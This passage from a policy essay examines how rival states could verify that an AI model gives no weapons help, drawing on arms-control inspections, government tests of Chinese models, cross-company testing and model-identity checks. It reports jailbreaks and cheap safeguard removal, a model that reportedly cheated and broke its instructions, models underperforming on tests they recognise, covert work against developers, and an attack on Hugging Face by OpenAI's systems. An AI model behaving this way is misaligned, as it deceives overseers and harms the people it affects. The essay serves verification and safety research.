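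Because Iraq had lied earlier, later searches that found nothing were also hard to believe. In 2002 Kelly thought it "remotely possible" that Iraq had ended its programme. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stocks of biological or chemical weapons, and no sign that a biological programme had continued after 1996. A host that has once falsely claimed its model gives no help with weapons could likewise be disbelieved, however many tests find no such help.

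### Why missiles were easier than microbes

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) score treaties out of 100 for the strength of their verification rules. START gets 58.7 and the INF Treaty 53.7, but the biological weapons treaty gets only 18.8. The researchers think the American and Soviet agreements scored well because both sides were equally keen and able to demand strict inspections. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure the rules as written.

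The missile inspections went more smoothly than the laboratory inspections, and Soviet cheating explains this better than politics does. The Soviet Union was running a secret germ weapons programme at the time and had far less to hide about its INF missiles. Politics can't be the whole explanation, because the same two powers were inspecting each other's missiles and laboratories in the same years, and relations were warmer in 1993 than in 1988.

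But the United States was innocent both times it hosted inspectors, so guilt doesn't explain what happened there. In Utah, Soviet inspectors had to establish whether a crate was shorter than 3.68 metres, which they could settle by measuring it. In Arkansas, Soviet experts had to judge what the Americans meant to do with old fermenters. They disagreed, so Kalinin could write whatever conclusion he wanted.

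A search can also succeed without fine measurement if the suspicion is specific enough. In the late 1990s American intelligence believed that North Korea was building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ni. American inspectors went there twice and found nothing wrong, as Leon Sigal recounts in *Verifying a missile accord with North Korea* (2002). In October 2000 the two governments jointly declared that the visits had removed American concerns about the site. State A would hope for a null report like this one, from a hostile tester that expected to find something. But the visits covered only one site, and two years later North Korea acknowledged a secret uranium programme. A null report on a declared model would likewise cover only that model.

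The biological visits are the closest of these cases to a test of what an AI model can do. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a model that explains how to grow a virus can help a medical student or a weapons scientist. In both cases the visitors depend on the host for access and explanations, and a short list of forbidden objects doesn't help them.

Some differences between these inspections and AI testing make the AI claim easier to check. Nobody doubted that the Soviet fermenters could produce germs for weapons, and the dispute was about their purpose. A no-uplift claim is about what the model can do, so State B's testers don't have to judge anyone's intentions. They can also try the model out, whereas Davis and Kelly couldn't switch on a fermenter to see what it would produce. And State A could keep an unaltered copy of the model for a second team to test, but nobody can inspect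 a laboratory as it was before it was cleaned.

Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is the closest equivalent in AI to inspecting the crates in Utah. In a practice network such as Zero Energy, both sides can check the same logs to see whether the model gained administrator control. In biology, testers would usually have to rely on judgment, as the inspectors did in Arkansas, to decide how useful an answer was.

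The biological visits also left no shared record. The American and British teams reported only to their own capitals, and their reports were still secret in 2002. Western officials came to disagree widely about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival, and no outsider could check the evidence. At Votkinsk, by contrast, the two sides recorded their measurements on the same form, and each kept a copy.

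## What has been learned from rivals testing each other's AI models?

Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk and Obolensk, American officials can usually test a Chinese AI model without an invitation, because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A rival can download such an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and test it however it likes. The American government has done this repeatedly since 2025. Chinese institutes have tested American models with much less access, and in 2025 two American companies tested each other's models by agreement.

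None of these testers were trying to disprove a government's claim that a model gives no help with weapons, so they are an imperfect guide to how State B would behave. They are still a closer match than the cases involving fermenters and missile crates.

### Publishing the weights is not an invitation

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) announced a model called GLM-5.3. Before publishing the model's weights, the company warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

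Z.ai gave testers more freedom than any host in a treaty would, because it can't delay their visas, watch what they try, or expel them when they are close to finding something. But the release was not evidence that the model was harmless, since Z.ai had just said the opposite. A developer that never claims its model is harmless has no false claim for testers to expose, so the penalty K in the earlier calculation is roughly zero. It may even be negative, because hacking nearly as well as the best American models is good advertising for a cheap one.

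Z.ai wasn't trying to reassure Washington either. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on its models. Whatever the motive, a developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model as easily as those of a safe one, so publishing them doesn't show whether a model is safe.

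Open weights are more useful to a third country such as State C. Several groups published tests of GLM-5.3 within about two months of its release, starting with the American government and then Anthropic. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular reported successful multistage attacks and also found that the model had broken its instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). All of these testers come from the United States or countries friendly to it, but C doesn't have to trust any of them, because it can rent computers and repeat the tests.

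### What the American government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. Its assessments of Chinese models include the following, newest first.

| Model and date of report | What CAISI tested | A main finding | Help with weapons or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Cyber skills | The most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far | Cyber |
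| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Writing exploits; attacking a practice network | No top-severity exploit in 41 tasks; the best models averaged 20 | Cyber |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General and cyber skills, security, safeguards | Cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber; willingness to answer sensitive biology questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the best American models | Cyber skills only |
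| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Eight benchmarks, plus censorship | Solved 40% of one set of hacking problems; GPT-5 solved 73.5% | Cyber skills only |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models answered 8% | Malicious requests; cyber skills |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

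The results of the Kimi K3 test can look reassuring or alarming. Moonshot AI launched the model on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few cyber tests. In the main one, they gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

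But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The testers concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. A government could quote the 0 out of 41 to justify clearing the model or the 1 out of 10 to justify banning it.

Of these reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to covering biological weapons, with a set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only willingness and detail and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would have scored as badly as one that gave equally detailed, correct ones.

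These results therefore provide very little evidence about biological uplift. Unlike Hong and colleagues, CAISI didn't compare people working with a model to people working without one. The American government is still working out how to measure uplift well, and NIST is taking public comments on draft guidance for doing so until February 2027.

### How hard did the testers try?

The argument for hostile testers is that they keep searching after a friendly one would have stopped. On the public evidence, CAISI didn't.

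CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, although it had the weights on its own servers and could have trained the refusals away before testing. It said that its safeguard results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from its successor, GLM-5.3, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI also used fairly standard software to let GLM-5.2 act as an agent, and capped the work on each task (at 300 messages for the exploit tests). These choices are sensible for comparing models, but a determined enemy could do much more with the model than these tests did.

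The work was also brief. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared a week after that model's release. If a month's search has a 50% chance of finding uplift, as in the earlier example, a 22-day search has about a 40% chance and a week's search about 15%.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed a faster schedule, in which the Commerce Department would publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). At the same rate, 72 hours gives about 7%. Three days may be enough time to warn people about an obvious danger, but it is much too short for a null report to mean anything.

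I don't think this refutes the theory, though it should make people less confident in it.

The Chinese developers hadn't claimed that their models were harmless, so CAISI had no such claim to disprove. It mainly wanted to know how far China had fallen behind, and a tester can stop once it has enough results to rank the models. American agencies may also have searched harder in secret. The House committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex that State C will not see.

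### Who chooses the tests?

DeepSeek's own figures showed its V4 Pro model performing as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two chose different tests. CAISI's included some that DeepSeek couldn't have seen, and CAISI had fixed the list in advance, so it couldn't drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well.

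CAISI combines the results into one score by treating models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7% of the time.

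This is a good way to rank models, but a low rank doesn't establish that a model gives no help with weapons. A model eight months behind the best may still help a great deal.

CAISI tried to test the models fairly. It reproduced some of the developers' own scores to make sure it was running their models properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. A hostile tester could easily have left out that prompt, and few readers would have noticed.

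The safeguards comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, with the companies' filters on. It tested GLM-5.2's weights without any added filters, and did not test Z.ai's own online service. CAISI's reason is that anyone can run GLM-5.2 this way, which is true and matters for security. But Z.ai could fairly reply that CAISI had compared a finished American product with a Chinese component. If A and B were testing each other, they would need to agree beforehand whether to test finished products or weights alone.

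CAISI also tests for things unrelated to weapons. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English). The American government can reasonably want to know this, but testing for it makes the whole exercise look more political to a Chinese reader.

### What happens to the findings

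American politicians have readily used the results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. He also said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

So the American government would like to hear both that a Chinese model is weak and that it is unsafe. This makes it harder to apply Myers's argument about unexpected verdicts from biased advisers. A finding that Kimi K3 trails American models isn't unexpected, because it reflects well on the country that paid for the test.

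CAISI's technical staff have nevertheless published results that do not support Lutnick's argument. They found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. None of the publicly available attacks they tried could trick it into carrying out an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Britain's AISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking skills, placing it four to seven months behind the best closed models. This agreement is some evidence that CAISI reports what it finds, though AISI is hardly neutral.

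Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial interest when it tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They also pointed out that defenders could use the model's skills. Two months later, the House committees cited Anthropic's work to argue that Chinese models endanger the United States.

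The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They may be right, but someone who believes this has little reason to change their mind when a report finds nothing. The Soviet officer reasoned similarly when he took the lack of evidence in Arkansas as proof of good hiding.

Chinese responses have mostly concerned American motives. The editors who translated the Washington think tank's report told readers that it was not objective fact, and that talk of security threats served to lobby for action against China. The report did include a checkable result, that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry complained of double standards when the US Treasury Secretary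 floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. That dispute was mainly about whether Chinese companies had copied American models, not about CAISI's tests.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese testers are at a large disadvantage because the best American models are closed (their developers don't release the weights) and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. A Chinese institute that gets access as an ordinary user has to test the model with its filters on. If it found that the model gave no help with weapons, that would mainly be evidence that the safeguards work, rather than that the model lacks the ability to help.

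The best-known Chinese study is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The study covers seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and tests leading American models alongside Chinese ones.

The laboratory found that no model it tested could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but that the leading models were better than human experts at spotting errors in laboratory instructions for biology. The newsletter Import AI, written by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, covered the work under the heading "China cares about the same safety risks as us". No American test of a Chinese model seems to have had as friendly a reception in Beijing.

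It probably helped that the laboratory wasn't singling out American models. Its findings applied to both countries, so nobody had to concede anything.

A more recent Chinese finding caused more trouble. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that the technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The claim was about software security, not weapons, but it shows that China, too, can use a technical finding as a reason not to buy the other side's product.

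### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The closest thing to rival testing by consent was between two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results simultaneously that August. Each used the other's models through the normal developer interface, with some external filters relaxed, and neither handed over its weights.

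Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at resisting users' attempts to override developers' instructions, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

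These results are encouraging in that both companies published findings that favoured a competitor, as well as unflattering ones, and neither withdrew. But the companies mostly tested how the models tend to behave, not the most help they could give a weapons maker. A model that agrees to help with a biological weapon may not know enough to be useful.

States would find it much harder to copy the rest of the arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, under the same government and courts, and both gain if customers and regulators think the industry takes safety seriously. Neither expects the other to attack it with a virus. If OpenAI had found a way to get weapons help from Claude, it would have had no military use for the method and a strong reason to tell Anthropic.

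That same summer, however, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though it said it would keep access open for safety testing. A similar exception would be useful between states, because a trade dispute could otherwise end the tests.

Governments could begin by sharing their methods of testing for dangerous abilities, as Sheehan (2026) suggests in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He argues that American officials can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they are testing for a danger, but can often tell from a technical conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it. However, he says that explaining how to test for an ability can come close to explaining how to build it.

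### Has anyone cleared a rival's model?

No government appears to have tested a rival state's model for weapons uplift and published a report that it found none. The Shanghai laboratory's finding on cyberattacks comes closest, but it covered Chinese models too, and the testers probably could not turn off the American companies' filters. The finding is also badly out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into a hardened network unaided. CAISI reported 0 out of 41 for Kimi K3, but the same report found real attacking ability elsewhere.

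This doesn't mean that rivals suppress good news, since they focus on the most capable models, which are the least likely to deserve a clean report, and nobody has asked CAISI to confirm a no-uplift claim. A tester also has little reason to announce that it tested a weaker model and found nothing notable. An agreement between A and B would therefore have to commit them in advance to publishing whatever they find, or C would hear only about the tests that found something.

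American testers may lose their easy access to Chinese models. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments have both signalled that they want to limit open-weight models, and that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions on them. If Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, American testers will need permission to examine those models, as Chinese testers already do with the best American ones.

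## What access would the red team need, and how would it know the model is the real one?

State B's experts need only a customer's account to test a safeguards claim. To test an inability claim, they need nearly everything the developer's own engineers have, including a copy of the model without safeguards and the means to train it further. They also need to know that State A gave them the model it really uses, not a weaker one.

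### Five levels of access

Each level in this table adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the testers can do | Claim they can test | What a null report leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Question the model as customers do | Safeguards | Whether the model could help someone who got past the safeguards, or who works for the host |
| Safeguards off | Question a copy that doesn't refuse, with the filters off | Threshold, for people who only chat with the model | What the model could do with tools |
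| Tools and software | Let the model search, run programs and work for days | Threshold, for skilled and well-equipped users | Better software, and further training |
| Further training | Train a copy on material they choose | Threshold, for a hostile state; inability, in part | Training material and methods the testers didn't have |
| Weights in a guarded room | Run, alter and look inside the model on a machine that both sides watch | Inability, as far as any test can | Help that nobody thought to look for |

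If B can test the model only through the public interface, it learns whether its own experts could beat the safeguards that month, but almost nothing about what A's army could do with the model.

To turn the safeguards off, the developer has to supply a differently trained copy of the model, like the "helpful-only" Claude that Anthropic's red team used, because the refusals are in the weights. B then tests a model that A's customers never use, and has to trust A that the copy differs only in its refusals. B could avoid this by starting from the customers' version and training the refusals away itself, but that requires the fourth level of access.

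Tools matter because a model on its own only produces text. AISI's Zero Energy test worked at the third level, with software that let the models act on a network for many hours. If a model fails such a test, the cause may be the software, so B's experts should bring their own software rather than rely on A's.

Some developers already let customers train a copy of a model through an online service. The training runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the training material, and B may not want to send A its best weapons questions. Testing in a guarded room avoids this problem if A can't read what B loads onto the machine. It also lets the testers examine the model's internal activity, which might reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, though nobody can yet use this method to list all the knowledge a model contains.

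Even in the guarded room, B can only report that its experts had everything they asked for and still failed. Each level of access exposes more of A's secrets than the last, so B should ask for the lowest level that tests the claim A has made. If that claim is only about a filter, demanding the weights would look like spying and would probably be spying.

### How much does effort change the result?

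OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to find a model's worst case. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. It first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Then it gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats. Separately, it rewarded the model for solving problems from hacking competitions.

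The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models then available, but OpenAI judged that any advance was small and released the weights. METR reviewed the method and published a summary that October.

This was a threshold claim, and OpenAI tested it at the fourth level of access or above, which gives far better evidence than an afternoon of typed questions. But OpenAI chose the training tasks, decided when to stop, and wanted to release the model, so B would have all its usual objections. B can address them in this case by repeating the training with more effort, because the weights are public. The result is also dated, because a government that claimed today that its model was no more dangerous than o3 would be making a modest claim about a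 weak model.

The result can also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, a model is allowed to use. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI let models attack practice networks with different token limits. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million, which required no extra skill from the person running the attack, improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

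The effects of other kinds of effort have varied widely. Z.ai's own prompt gave GLM-5.2 a small gain in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra reached many Zero Energy successes only after a day. Nobody can predict which kind will matter for a new model, so the testers have to try them all.

A report that finds no uplift should therefore show results at several levels of effort, not just the last one. If B doubles its budget three times and the model gets no closer to a working attack, that is much stronger evidence than if the model got closer each time and was still improving when the money ran out. A report with only the last result would hide this difference, since it would find no uplift in either case.

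### What else the testers need

Finding rare dangerous answers takes a lot of computing power. If a model gives one once in 1,000 attempts, B needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost, 3,000 long runs would cost about $500,000, which a government can easily afford. The harder problem is that A may own the computers. If the testing takes place in a guarded room on A's territory, A can weaken the search by supplying one slow machine, without refusing anything. The agreement should therefore fix the amount of computing power as well as the number of months.

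The team needs people who can judge a dangerous answer and people who are good at getting one, and few people can do both. A virologist who has never used the model may need weeks of practice before her failure to get a dangerous answer is good evidence that the model won't give one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that for evaluators in general, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

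B's experts also have to choose their questions without giving A notice, and change them as they learn more. A host may deliberately make the model underperform in a test the host recognises, and the model may do the same in a test it recognises, so B should treat a poor result on questions A has seen as weak evidence.

The last requirement is a baseline, a measure of what people can do without the model. Suppose 5% of people can finish a set of tasks unaided, a little less than in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and a model doubles that rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than five times the group size in that trial. A and B could use easier tasks that more people complete, but they would then have to agree that success on the easy tasks is evidence of how people would do on the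 hard ones.

They will also disagree about what "without the model" means. A will want the comparison group to have the best open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, because A's own model then adds less. B can reply that this makes the test too lenient, because the measured uplift of A's model could shrink to nothing as open-weight models improve, even if A's model hasn't changed. For B's own safety, a comparison with what people can get today makes more sense, but the two sides have to agree on the comparison before anyone sees a result.

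### What do trusted evaluators get now?

The outsiders with the deepest access today are people the developers trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR now has "employee-like access" to the company. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

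OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study whether models behave as their developers intend, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

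| Evaluators | What they examine | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
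| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Copies of the model saved during the run, and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
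| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse the models' internals | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Critics think OpenAI's terms are too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says it doesn't have that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any serious conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another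 way.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

#### What the public version leaves out

Access to withheld material can change what an evaluator concludes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of its risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, so that judgment will need revisiting as the models improve.

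In a second example from the same report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two but described a higher true figure as plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

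Testers should see raw results as well as summaries. METR (2026) found in an earlier review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was minor, but the survey was small, and METR judged that the company's evidence didn't support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

Readers outside the company see less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions had been made. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for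 others to verify.

If an allied parliament can't see the evidence, State C certainly won't. State B poses a different problem, because its experts can tell their own government whatever State A redacts from their published findings.

B would also want a different kind of access. Most of these evaluators study how a company behaves and how its models behave in training, so they need access to staff, messages and internal records. An uplift team needs very deep access to one model and much less to the company. It could do without the internal messages, which would suit A, although a few interviews with the developer's own weapons testers would still help. But it would want to train the model on weapons material, and A may be less willing to allow that than to give the team desks and staff passes.

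### How can B know it is the same model?

Even if B gets everything it asks for, tests for four months and finds nothing, A could have handed over a weaker model and kept the real one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models, along with protecting both sides' secrets and making the tests work at all.

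The usual answer starts with a fingerprint, which programmers call a hash. This is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single weight, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody can in practice build a second file with the same one. It also doesn't reveal the weights, so A can safely publish it. The check then has four steps:

1. A calculates the fingerprint of the declared model's weights and gives it to B, ideally before B has asked for a test.
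2. When the test begins, B calculates the fingerprint of the file on the test machine, with its own software, and confirms that the two match.
3. B tests that file. If it trains an altered copy, it records that copy's fingerprint too, so that a panel can later replay the result on the right version.
4. During and after the test, a checker compares the fingerprint with that of the model A has in use.

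Ordinary software can do the first three steps today, but these steps prove only that B tested the file A named at the start. Every fingerprint will match even if that file is a weak model.

The fourth step connects the tested model to the model in actual use, and it is much harder. A can show a checker the right file on a disk while its servers run a different one. Fingerprints can also differ without any cheating. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even though the model behaves almost identically. Training away the refusals changes it too. A would have to declare each version and, where possible, give B the exact procedure that turns one into another, so that B can run it and get the same result.

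B could also put the same questions to the tested file and to A's public service, and compare the answers. This would expose a clumsy substitution. But AI chips don't always produce identical output from the same model, so the comparison has to allow for small differences and could miss a slightly altered model.

#### Attested hardware

Some AI chips can measure the program and weights as they load and sign the measurement with a secret key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the key can check the signature remotely to confirm what was loaded. These chips can also create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only code both sides have approved. B's questions could be run on A's weights there without either side seeing the other's secrets.

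Nvidia already sells chips with such features. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state, and A would have the chips in its own building. If A extracted the key, it could sign anything. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and added the problem of suppliers that one side doesn't trust. A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a signature from an American-designed chip. Today's technology is good enough to stop a company's employees from secretly swapping a model, but probably not to stop a government from doing so.

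#### A jointly trusted data centre

A and B could instead build a small data centre that they both guard, and run the tests there. They could also use it to check step four. A would keep records of the answers its model gave in normal use, and the joint centre would rerun a random sample on the fingerprinted weights to see whether the answers matched.

A computing centre that both states trust needs the least new science, but two hostile governments would have to agree on the building, the chips, the guards and the wiring. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed trusted clusters as something for researchers to develop. The centre could be quite small if it only had to run one model. Eight Nvidia H100 chips can run Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, though the largest models and any further training would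 take more.

#### Cryptographic proofs

The newest option is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve, which the company built with academic and industry partners. The host first commits to its weights with something like a fingerprint, and can then attach to any answer a proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights, and B doesn't have to trust A's chips.

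Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a checker can verify it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times the computing needed just to run the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

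No company will multiply its computing bill by 72 to prove every answer, but it doesn't have to. Suppose A secretly uses another model for 1% of requests, and a checker demands proofs for 300 requests picked at random after the answers have gone out. The checker has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one substitution. At the prototype's speed of 110 tokens a second, one chip could produce all 300 proofs in about 47 minutes.

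The checker has to sample from all of A's traffic, because A could recognise requests from B's own accounts and answer only those honestly. The checker would then see some customers' questions, which is a privacy problem. The code is also only a prototype. Its developers don't promise that the paper, the formally checked version and the running program match exactly, so people will have to check that by hand.

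The proof also covers only the traffic that A discloses. If A's army runs a different model on its own computers, nobody will ask for a proof of that model's answers.

### What about models that nobody declared?

Undeclared models are normal, so A could have them without cheating. Developers use new models internally for months before release, and OpenAI is giving Transluce at least one model that it has never released. Some dangers appear even earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, because the problems began much earlier in development.

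One remedy is to test whichever model is strongest on a given date, without waiting for a release. METR tried this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. B could ask for the same at short notice, on dates it chose, but it would still have to trust that A had shown it the strongest model.

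#### Watching the chips

To find models that A hides, B has to watch the computers that could train them. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that known data centres account for all their work and checking that there are no hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is easier than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras, which requires A's consent but no new technology.

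Once they know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One idea is to let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside it. The group could answer users' questions but would be inefficient as part of a giant training run. Another idea is to compare a data centre's records with measurements of its power use. A would then have to show that it had too few unexplained hours to have trained a secret model.

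This could make it hard to hide a new frontier model, if the devices worked as intended. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks staff for their loyalty.

#### Later training

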